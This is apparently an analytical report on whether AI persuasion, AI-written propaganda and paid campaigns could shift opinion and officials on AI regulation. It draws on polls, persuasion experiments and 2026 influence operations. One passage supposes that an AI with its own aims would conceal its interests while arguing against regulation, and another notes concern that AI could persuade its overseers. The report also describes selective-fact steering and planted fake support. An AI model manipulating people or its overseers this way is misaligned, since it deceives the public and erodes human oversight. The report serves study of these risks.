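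In October 2026, 76% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), published the same month, reports that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

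Wording probably explains part of that ten-point difference. People can answer "too little" just to criticize the government, but by choosing "more regulation" they endorse something. The two surveys also questioned different people, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from the wording. Putting each question to a random half of the same sample would isolate that effect.

Questions about speed produce a similar spread. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought in September that AI was developing too quickly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll from about the same time in which only half of voters said so. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that, with another wording, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, though the word "bipartisan" may have attracted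 some who would oppose an ordinary regulator. An opponent of regulation could make the public look noticeably less supportive just by choosing the question.

The table shows the party breakdown where the polls give one, in percent.

| Poll | View | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76 | 86 | 72 | 68 |
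| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 66 | 74 | 56 | 61 |
| Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 64 | 76 | not given | 54 |

Majorities in both parties are on the same side, with a gap of 13 to 22 points. Some of the gap may reflect who is in power, since a Democrat who says the government does too little is also criticizing a Republican administration. Voters don't yet have a clear party line to follow. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

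For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulating AI. Average support was well above the midpoint in every country. It was highest in China, the UK and the US and lowest in South Africa and India.

Participants also chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, which is a harder test than asking whether AI needs rules. They chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time, against 44% for proposals that put innovation first, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The preference for government control over self-regulation by companies was about a quarter as large, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. When participants rated the proposals separately, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint.

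Support for regulating AI is broad, but people are not very particular about the kind. Someone who wanted weak rules might have more success presenting voluntary standards as a form of regulation than arguing that AI needs no regulation.

Recent national polls are less informative about catastrophic risk. Labow found that about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but people could give that answer while thinking of anything from a runaway superintelligence to a faulty benefits system. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a more direct but older poll from 2023, in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That was easy to agree with, because the question didn't involve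 giving anything up.

AI is a lower priority for Americans than these majorities suggest. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but still ranked it behind inflation and the economy. Support for more regulation had also risen six points since December 2025, so a campaign against regulation would have had to overcome that trend to show any gain.

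### Studies in which AI is the issue

No published randomized experiment appears to have tested a chatbot that argues for or against regulating AI in general. Some of the 707 issues in Hackenburg and colleagues' study may touch on AI, but its main results are averages over many issues.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* comes closest to testing advocacy. Chatbots urged UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions. One of the eight, from the civil liberties group Liberty, opposed facial recognition, so the AI was arguing against a use of AI. Across all the petitions, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 in March 2026. The September results were fairly consistent across petitions, so the chatbots probably won signatures against facial recognition too. But many people object to facial recognition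 because they dislike surveillance, and may have no opinion on whether a government should license AI developers.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) dealt more directly with AI regulation but was less a test of persuasion. In the study, 4,088 Americans chatted with one of six models, either about a policy topic or, in the control group, about travel. Of the 65 policy proposals, 34 concerned chatbots, for example whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations without telling them, or avoid romantic relationships with users. The researchers did not ask the models to argue for anything, and their only standing instruction to the models was to keep their name and maker secret.

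About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers about chatbots changed by an average of 1.30, compared with 0.94 for answers about taxes, benefits, climate and voting. These averages count movement in either direction, so opposite changes add up instead of cancelling out, and they include the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer the same question twice. The 1.30 therefore shouldn't be read as a persuasive effect of 13 points on a 100-point scale. The larger change for chatbots still suggests that opinions about rules for AI are less settled than opinions about older political issues.

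Hewitt and colleagues also compared the average changes with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the proposals in small groups. The changes tended to go in the same direction. This is mildly reassuring about what chatbots do when nobody has told them to persuade, though a general match across 34 proposals could hide a slant on the few that matter most to AI companies. The proposals were also about how chatbots should behave, and a person might want polite, predictable chatbots without wanting a law to require them.

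Research on attitudes to AI risk gives some idea of which arguments might work. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Bullock and colleagues also analyzed a 2023 US survey and found more support for slowing or banning advanced AI among people who saw it as risky or trusted the government, and less among people who trusted AI companies.

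Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as risky wanted more regulation, but found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in government or technology firms. If risk perception causes the support, a campaign against regulation would do better to argue that AI is safe than that AI companies are trustworthy. But both surveys show only correlations, and people who favour regulation for some other reason may come to see AI as riskier.

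### An hour at Harvard

A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 tested the opposite kind of argument, that AI could destroy humanity, with a human making the case. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

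Before and after, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The table breaks down the change in the estimates by how much people said they had already heard about the subject. (One person who had heard nothing is left out.)

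| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience was very unusual, since 93% agreed even before the talk that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in the national poll. There was no control group, so the arguments may not explain all of the change. Some people may have felt obliged to raise their estimate after hearing the speaker, who co-authored the study. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys.

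The survey also included no question about regulation. Someone could give a high estimate because they were told to imagine companies going unimpeded, and a listener convinced that disaster was likely might demand strict laws or decide that laws were hopeless.

How the change varied with familiarity is more useful than the overall rise, even though the groups were tiny. The groups began with similar estimates, and the newcomers moved most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides a little support, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. If this holds for AI policy, opinion should become harder to move as people become more familiar with the subject.

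### Choosing between invented AI policies

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 could steer people toward one of three made-up policy proposals. In AI policy, one of five themes, the proposals differed in their effects on the safety and control of language models, the speed of development, and public trust. The persuader knew all the effects of every proposal, while the person being persuaded knew only some of them.

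The persuader could win by choosing which facts to reveal. Suppose someone wants safe models, fast development and public trust, and starts out preferring proposal C. The persuader truthfully tells them that C would make models less safe and that A would speed up development, but doesn't mention that B would both speed up development and increase public trust. The person picks A, although B would have suited them better.

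In one version, participants role-played someone with assigned values. In another, they used their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. When o3 could see those survey answers, it won 94% of its games, compared with 54% for human persuaders. When it couldn't, it won 43% and the humans won 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A persuader who revealed facts at random would have won about 7.5% of games against a perfectly rational opponent.

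The 94% comes from only 18 games. If the themes came up equally often, roughly four of those games were about AI. The researchers discarded 224 of the 422 games in that version because the participant's first choice didn't fit their survey answers, and another 52 because they were unfinished. When the researchers relaxed these exclusions, o3's lead over the human persuaders was significant, but its gain from seeing people's values no longer was.

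This is weak evidence about opinion on real AI policy, because nobody already had a position on the invented proposals, and people who know they lack information have good reason to listen. But most voters are in a similar position when legislators publish competing AI bills. A voter who firmly wants AI regulated may not know which bill would do that, and could end up supporting the weakest one even if everything they heard was true.

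### Inferring from other issues

The polls and these small studies suggest that opinion on AI regulation would move more than opinion on most political issues. Voters have no settled party position to follow, and few have heard detailed arguments about licensing or liability. The largest effect in the election experiments came on an obscure subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The specific rules in an AI bill probably resemble that measure more than they resemble a presidential race.

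Because most people already want AI to be regulated, a chatbot has more room to move opinion against regulation than towards it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started with relatively low agreement and 3.7 points among those who started with relatively high agreement. These figures compare the AI with humans, so they don't give the AI's total effect in either group. But if the total effect follows the same pattern, it would favour the side that wants to weaken regulation.

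On the other hand, the published averages may be too high for this subject, because researchers often choose issues on which people can be persuaded, as they did for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. People can also support regulation for many reasons, including worries about jobs, children, privacy and catastrophe, so someone persuaded to drop one reason may still support it.

Experience with AI might also make people harder to persuade, since they can compare a chatbot's claims about AI with the AI they use at work. The polls show little sign that using AI changes people's minds about regulation. According to Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 73% of daily AI users thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 76% of people who never used it. Daily use also doesn't teach people what a regulation would do. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a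 court case will doubt a claim that AI is reliable, but has learned nothing about whether a licensing law would bankrupt small firms.

People might also discount an AI that argues its own case. In the University of Southern California survey, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres. Most daily AI users distrusted the companies too but kept using their products. People can evidently rely on what a chatbot tells them even if they distrust the company that makes it.

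Warnings could make listeners more careful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. In one of its studies, some participants were also told the model's motives. In the UK campaign experiment, disclosing a chatbot's instructions also made it considerably less persuasive. But neither result shows what happens when listeners can see that the chatbot's maker would profit from the policy. Studies of opinion on AI regulation need to test this, and a researcher could do so quite easily by having a chatbot that names its maker, a chatbot that doesn't, and a human each make the same argument against a licensing bill.

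Distrust would weaken persuasion most when an AI company's own chatbot openly opposed a bill. An outside group could try to avoid that distrust by presenting the same argument as coming from small businesses or patients. An AI system with aims of its own would have strong reason not to mention its interests, and could instead talk about jobs or competition with China.

One overt conversation typically moves opinion by about ten points. That seems a reasonable guess for a specific and unfamiliar AI rule, though the true figure could well be higher. The general belief that AI needs regulation would probably move less. Both guesses are based on other issues, and a single well-designed experiment could overturn them.

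### Changing positions and changing priorities

Even an effect of that size would be unlikely to eliminate the majority that wants more regulation. Labow found that 21% of Americans had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Suppose all of them asked a chatbot about AI regulation and every chatbot openly argued against it. In Kalla's experiment, one conversation that openly argued against a person's existing view changed the answers of about 21 people in 100. At that rate, support for more regulation would fall by about 3 points, from 66% to 63%. If the conversations were twice as effective, support would fall to 60%. Even if every supporter had one such conversation, 52% of Americans would still want more regulation at the rate Kalla measured.

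Support for a particular bill is more vulnerable than support for regulation in general. A bill may start with 52% support, and many of its supporters may be nearly neutral, so a loss of 3 points would leave it with minority support. General polls on regulation don't measure how firmly people hold their views or how many would keep them if a bill came with costs.

Opponents of regulation might not need to change anyone's position if they can make supporters care less about the issue. Supporters who care less stop writing to legislators and vote on other issues. A chatbot could encourage this while agreeing with the user. Asked about an AI bill, it might say that rules are sensible, that experts are already working on them, and that the cost of housing will affect the user's family much sooner. All of that could be true. Pollsters who asked only whether the government should do more would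 not detect any change.

The persuasion experiments provide very little evidence about whether AI can change how important people consider an issue. Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants how important each issue was to them, but used the answers to tailor the AI's arguments. After the conversation, they measured participants' positions again but did not repeat the question about importance. The Harvard survey included a question about priority, and the ratings rose.

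The petition experiments come closest to measuring how much people care, because signing a petition depends on caring as well as agreeing. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who did. Two-thirds of the public favour more AI regulation, so chatbots could prompt many supporters to act. They might also be able to discourage supporters from acting, but the experiments tested only encouragement, and the techniques that get people to sign immediately may have no equivalent for making them lose interest.

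Lowering the salience of AI regulation is also difficult. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where dramatic events have strongly affected public preferences. One serious AI accident could undo months of reassurance. A chatbot that brings up AI regulation to play it down also reminds the user that the issue exists, so it might have to wait until the user raises it. Researchers could test some of this by having chatbots reassure one group and have no contact with another. A month later, they would ask both groups to rank the issues facing the country and count how many people in each write to a legislator.

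## AI-written content already in the debate over AI policy

People have already used AI to write propaganda about AI policy. The table lists the main cases that investigators described in 2026, along with one campaign by paid human influencers for comparison.

| Campaign | Who acted | AI-written material | Apparent aim | Reported activity or reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Probably a Chinese company working for provincial governments | Comments and cartoons | Turn Americans against data centres | No engagement on the 59 accounts traced |
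| "Tech and Tariffs" | Probably people working in China's interest | Comments and cartoons | Discredit US trade and technology policy | Little or no engagement on most posts |
| Anti-data-centre Facebook pages | Unknown, often with administrators in Bangladesh | Images | Advertising income | Thousands of likes on many images |
| Fake accounts supporting the chipmaker Nvidia | A network for hire, client not identified | Not established | Looser limits on chip exports | Thousands of posts |
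| Influencers hired through Urban Legend | Over 80 people, for various clients | Possibly some of the articles they shared | Mostly to support the AI industry | 14 million followers |

### Chinese accounts and American data centres

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT users who were probably in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign to what was probably the social media team of a private technology company. The team asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short comments and cartoons in English, which accounts posing as Americans then posted on X.

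The campaign focused on electricity bills. Grid operators hold "capacity auctions" to pay power stations for promising future supply, and the team asked for comic strips that blamed data centres for the rising price. The accounts posted these alongside links to real news stories. The price had in fact reached the auction's cap, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The campaign mainly deceived people about who was posting, so a rule requiring AI to use only accurate arguments would hardly have affected it.

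The "Tech and Tariffs" users wrote like people connected to China's public security system, though OpenAI could not identify their employer. One of them called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. They asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. AI was one of their subjects, along with tariffs, rare earths and 5G. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data, but OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts.

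OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale. Category One covers operations that stay on one platform and do not spread beyond their own accounts. OpenAI did not categorise the data centre campaign, but found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully either.

On 27 August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes posts about strain on the electricity grid and cartoons of data centre owners getting rich. X did not publish how many people had seen them.

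Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He told Business Insider that no real people had seen the posts and that they clearly belonged to the campaign OpenAI had already exposed. His search found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so some of the others may have received more engagement. By comparison, X's announcement received 3.2 million views.

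Some politicians made the campaign sound much larger. Chris Stewart, a former congressman who founded a group promoting AI safeguards, told Deseret News (2026) that the real number of accounts was "probably 200,000", not 200. But X had not explained what the other 199,800 were posting. Stewart also warned developers not to tell communities that China had duped them. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre project in Utah, had blamed China for the opposition to it. Nonprofits that he accused of taking Chinese money sued him.

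Public opposition to data centres is real. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from a survey in February and March. The posts Linvill found came before both surveys, so they probably didn't cause the increase. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, froze data centre construction in August and said he did so after listening to constituents, not because of anything from China.

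An accusation of foreign influence could therefore affect policy more than the influence itself. Legislators who believe bots wrote the objections have an excuse to ignore the people who actually object. Someone who wanted to defeat an AI safety bill could even post clumsy fake support for it, hoping that people would discover the fakes and distrust the bill's real supporters.

Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a big technology company with an interest in building them. OpenAI would benefit if people blamed China for opposition to data centres, but it would be embarrassed if ChatGPT had helped a foreign campaign succeed. Linvill's check is useful because he has neither interest and also found that the campaign had almost no audience.

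NewsRadio WFLA's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) reports that a separate analysis by the social media research firm Graphika found 119 fake accounts on 10 platforms posting AI-generated messages and images. Graphika linked the accounts to Spamouflage, a long-running operation affiliated with the Chinese state. That is more platforms than in either of OpenAI's cases, but it doesn't show how many people paid attention.

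In WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek says that Americans, not foreign accounts, were leading the online opposition. She knew of only two organized foreign campaigns. One network used AI-generated profile pictures and occasionally mentioned American technology companies; it may be the same 119 accounts. The other was a group of Facebook pages that used AI-made images to attack data centres, perhaps just to earn money.

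404 Media looked at pages of this kind and found many images with thousands of likes and hundreds of shares. The most visibly successful AI-made content in this debate therefore seems to have come from people with no particular interest in data centres. They had noticed what Americans already disliked and made content that appealed to it. The likes probably reflect existing agreement more than persuasion, although a steady supply of such images could keep the issue on people's minds.

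### Fake accounts on Nvidia's side

The largest known network of sockpuppets in the AI policy debate supported the industry. In November 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, described more than 400 apparent fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, which the group published in Model Republic, reports that the accounts had posted thousands of times since November 2025, mostly against export controls, which limit the AI chips American companies can sell to China. The accounts also defended Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attacked Anthropic's views on AI safety and dismissed calls to slow AI development.

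The accounts posed as a nurse's aide, a data scientist, a pencil-sketch artist and other ordinary people, mostly American. Dozens of them together sent more than 100 replies to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who advocates export controls. They answered members of Congress with insults such as "Peabrains". One account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes.

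Insults seldom persuade their targets, but these replies may have had another purpose. A legislator's staff could mistake them for public anger, and other people might decide that arguing for export controls was not worth the abuse.

It is uncertain who paid for the network. The investigation traced it to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed, and the same accounts supported a militia in Sudan's civil war. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Midas Project that the company had recently learned of the accounts and was trying to identify their source, so far without success. The accounts' support for Nvidia doesn't show that Nvidia hired them, because other companies and investors also profit from chip sales.

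The quoted posts don't show whether AI wrote them, either. A person working from a script could have produced the repeated phrases and careless spelling, and so could a model instructed to sound casual. The volume doesn't settle the question, because even 10,000 posts in a year would be fewer than 30 a day, which two or three people could type by hand. Until someone establishes whether AI wrote the posts, the case is good evidence that fake accounts are trying to influence AI policy, but not that they are using AI to do it.

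### Influencers with real audiences

A campaign can also hire people who already have followers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles about AI, apparently through the marketing firm Urban Legend. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, found at least two dozen AI campaigns by following the tracking links in the influencers' posts. Most of the posts did not disclose payment. Urban Legend declined to comment.

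The most common themes were support for the Trump administration's position on chip sales to China and attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI for being "woke". Most of the other articles opposed regulation or otherwise supported the industry, and only three urged caution about AI. One post disclosed that it was an advert and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other campaigns had links to a group associated with David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI.

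AI may have had a small part in this too. Several campaigns promoted unsigned editorials on Lyceum, a website that opened in June 2026. Dowdell reports that other editorials from the same account were rated as largely AI-generated, but AI detectors make mistakes, and the rating did not cover the promoted editorials.

*Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the influencers' combined following at 14 million. Fewer people than that may have seen the posts, since many people follow several of these influencers and miss most of what they post. Suppose a tenth of the 14 million were American adults who read one of the articles, and that it moved them 6 points, about as much as the static messages in the UK experiments. The average shift across roughly 270 million American adults would be about 0.03 points. If each of the 90 posts that Linvill found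 had instead moved 1,000 readers by the same amount, the average shift would have been 0.002 points.

Both numbers are tiny, but the influencers' is about 15 times larger because they already had an audience. Dowdell cites earlier WIRED reporting that Urban Legend pays its influencers for each click or other action, so its clients are buying attention, which AI-written text does not provide.

Open payment, or the suspicion of it, can also provoke a reaction. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that in January 2026 the Republican congressman Brian Mast publicly accused Nvidia of using "paid minions" to fight for chip sales to China. He was defending a bill that would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced chips to China and several other countries.

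These campaigns pushed American policy in opposite directions. The Chinese data centre posts encouraged people to resist the AI industry's expansion, while the fake accounts on Nvidia's side and most of the influencers supported fewer restrictions on it. The likely effect of Chinese-linked content also varies. Two Six Technologies, a firm that tracks foreign influence, found that in 2025 fake pro-China accounts began to stress China's strength in AI. Americans who come to believe that China is winning might well want less regulation at home, since companies often argue that rules would help China catch up.

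Opposing campaigns do not necessarily cancel out, because they had different audiences and addressed different policies. A person who turns against a local data centre may have no opinion on chip exports. But there is no sign so far that AI-written propaganda has given either side of the debate a large advantage.

### What ordinary chatbots say about AI

A chatbot's everyday answers could also influence the debate, even if nobody planned a campaign. Trabelsi and colleagues used three tests to study pro-AI bias. They first published the study in January 2026 and later repeated it with 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

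Researchers first gave models 100 requests for recommendations, such as the five best current investment sectors. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. The share ranged from 41% for investments to almost 100% for courses of study and start-ups. This shows that models mention AI a lot, but not that they are biased, because nobody knows how often AI belongs on such lists. The requests also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options right now, and other researchers have found that this kind of wording makes models recommend AI more often.

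Salaries provide a better test because there is a correct answer. The researchers took 2,004 American job records, half for AI jobs and half for closely matched jobs outside AI, and asked each model to estimate the pay. On average, the estimates were 11.0% too high for AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others. The researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

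In the last test, the models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications university programmes had awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% relative to similar computing programmes. The plausible range for this gap is 13% to 46%, but all 11 models erred in AI's favour, as they had on salaries.

None of this shows that chatbots are slanted for or against regulation. A chatbot that recommends a career in AI could also recommend licensing AI developers, just as a careers adviser can praise nuclear engineering and still want strict reactor inspections. Optimism about AI's growth could even make regulation seem more urgent. But the career and investment advice might indirectly increase opposition to regulation, since people who have put their savings and education into AI because of it stand to lose from rules that slow the industry.

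Two other studies relate more directly to policy. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a survey-based study in which models gave more positive answers than people did about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match humans across most mental tasks. In Finke and Casper's study, DeepSeek's model opposed further regulation of DeepSeek, but the question concerned one accusation against one company, and a model that defended its maker in that case could still support a law that applied to every developer.

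Testing chatbots on AI laws is harder than testing them on salaries, because no official record shows how favourable an answer about a licensing bill should be. Researchers could adapt the job-title test by describing a licensing rule and changing only whether it applied to AI developers or to another group, such as gene-editing laboratories. They could also tell the model either that the rule would apply to its maker or that it would apply only to a rival. If the model consistently found more fault with the rule when it applied to AI or to its maker, that would suggest a slant, although real differences between the industries might justify some of the gap.

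Researchers would have to repeat such an audit often, since a developer can change a chatbot's answers with an update. They would also need to test the kinds of requests that ordinary users make. A model might give a balanced answer to "Should AI be regulated?" but leave out the main argument for a bill when a student asks it to summarize the bill for homework.

### What investigators can miss

Investigators can describe only the operations they find, and they found several of these because the operators were careless. OpenAI could read the Chinese teams' instructions because the teams had typed them into ChatGPT. OpenAI says China's covert online operations emphasize Chinese open models that run on the operators' own computers, where no AI company can see the instructions. Linvill relied on an unusual hashtag, and Dowdell relied on tracking links. The accounts on Nvidia's side gave themselves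 away partly by posting nearly the same words, which operators can easily avoid by having a language model rephrase every post.

The known cases are therefore probably less well hidden than average. On Reddit, the accounts in the unauthorized experiment posted AI-written arguments for four months without forum members raising any suspicion. The network that supported Nvidia had been posting about chips for about a year before the Midas Project exposed it. Still, a campaign that changed national opinion would have to reach millions of people, and each additional reader might become suspicious, so several undetected campaigns of modest size are more plausible than one enormous one.

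Outsiders also have less data than they used to. The disinformation researcher DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms once gave researchers the posts from networks they had removed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of such networks between 2019 and 2024, often showing that an alarming campaign had almost no audience. It has since closed. X released no comparable data in August, so Linvill had to reconstruct part of the network himself.

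Even when researchers have the posts, engagement is only a rough guide to influence. DiResta describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms with about 706,000 tweets. About 84% received no likes, but the most successful tweet had more than 31,000 engagements.

Fake accounts can also inflate engagement counts by liking one another's posts. In October 2026, Graphika's *The #Americans* described three sets of pro-China activity aimed at that year's midterms, and most of the engagement came from inside the networks. One account, however, regularly attracted real users. In another case, the operators seem to have bought or hijacked an account with more than 200,000 followers. These accounts posted about elections and American democracy, but an operator could use the same methods to post about an AI bill.

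Low engagement can also mean that an operation is still at an early stage. The data centre team had asked ChatGPT to help with work reports, and one of these set out a plan for Facebook. The team would build believable personas with posts about daily life, keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed some, and use adverts to reach more people. An account following such a plan might have few readers in its first months and many more by the time it turns to politics.

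The number of views is more informative than the number of likes, since most people who read a post don't react to it. If nobody saw the data centre posts, they can't have changed anyone's mind, but a post with a million views and ten likes might have persuaded thousands of people or none. When a platform removes a network, it could test whether the posts persuaded people by surveying users who had just seen them and similar users who were about to. But even a very large survey would probably miss an effect as small as the estimates above.

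## Whether AI can persuade officials and other decision-makers

A persuasive effect too small to detect in a public survey could still decide a policy if it changed the minds of a few decision-makers. In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality board voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have phased down gas heaters. Takemura notes in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency regulates the air of more than 17 million residents, yet two changed votes would have reversed the decision. AI policy also depends on small groups, since a committee chair or a regulator can stop a rule that most voters support. Safety researchers worry that AI systems could persuade the people inside AI companies who oversee them.

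### From survey participants to officials

Experiments on paid members of the public, who had no decision to make afterwards, are a poor guide to how officials would respond. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested experts only as persuaders. The AI's lead over those experts was smaller when the people being persuaded knew more about the issue, and officials often know a lot about theirs. Officials also have a public record to defend and staff whose job is to find flaws in arguments.

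The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons in which ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, took part in the same experiment. None of the experiments were about AI. In 88% of the comparisons, the effects on the two groups did not differ significantly. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on ordinary people and only 30 had one on the elites. The similarity may therefore partly reflect treatments that moved neither group, which makes it weaker evidence that survey results apply to officials.

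The effects on elites and the public differed significantly for 43% of the treatments that moved the public and 63% of those that moved elites. Both figures are probably too high, because choosing cases in which one group moved a lot also selects cases in which chance exaggerated that group's response. The figures also don't show whether elites moved more or less than the public.

Lobbying is a closer parallel to an AI arguing its case to a legislator. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions, as measured by bill co-sponsorships and social media posts. If facts from a professional lobbyist have no detectable effect, an AI's long list of facts may not have much effect either.

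Three lobbyists are a small sample, though, and co-sponsoring a bill is a much bigger step than changing a privately reported opinion by a few points. Arguments that change opinions may also be poorly suited to producing action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the strategy that changed attitudes most was worse at getting people to act than all eight strategies designed for that purpose. No published experiment appears to have measured whether a conversation with an AI changes the mind of a legislator, regulator or policy adviser.

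### Letters from invented constituents

Legislators seem to respond to their constituents. *Writing Your Representatives* summarizes two randomized trials in which volunteers sent state legislators messages in favour of a bill. In New Hampshire, an average of three messages raised the share of legislators who voted for it by 20 percentage points. In Michigan, messages from the legislators' constituents raised it by about 12 points, according to the abstract quoted by Washington Monthly.

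The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could pass as a constituent. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they explain that student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues in 2020. They trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones. A program then sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023), the researchers made up the senders by combining common first names and surnames. They had also phoned about 30 offices to ask how much email the offices received, so that the study's emails would not look like spam.

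Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. On gun control and health, the response rates were nearly identical. On education, legislators answered the AI letters slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they answered the AI letters about 4 percentage points less often.

A reply is evidence that the letter passed as genuine, but not that it persuaded anyone, since an aide can thank a voter for writing without the legislator reconsidering anything. Some replies don't even show that the letter passed. One legislator answered a GPT-3 letter from "Rebecca Johnson", a single father, by asking whether Rebecca was the sender's real name. Silence doesn't mean that a legislator spotted a fake, since more than 80% of the human letters also received no answer.

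GPT-3 is obsolete, and a current model would be unlikely to make the Rebecca mistake. Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to look for details about the district, which GPT-3's letters often lacked, but newer models could supply them.

The larger limit may be that legislators have learned to discount bulk mail. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey in which the volume of messages had no effect on state legislators' responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. The paper's explanation is that email costs almost nothing to send, so a large number of messages no longer proves that many people care, and legislators rely on whether they trust the sender. The two trials are stronger evidence than a survey because they measured actual votes, but they involved small numbers of messages from real people. AI's main advantage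 is volume, which legislators seem to value least. If they respond to fake messages by trusting all mail less, real constituents will lose influence too.

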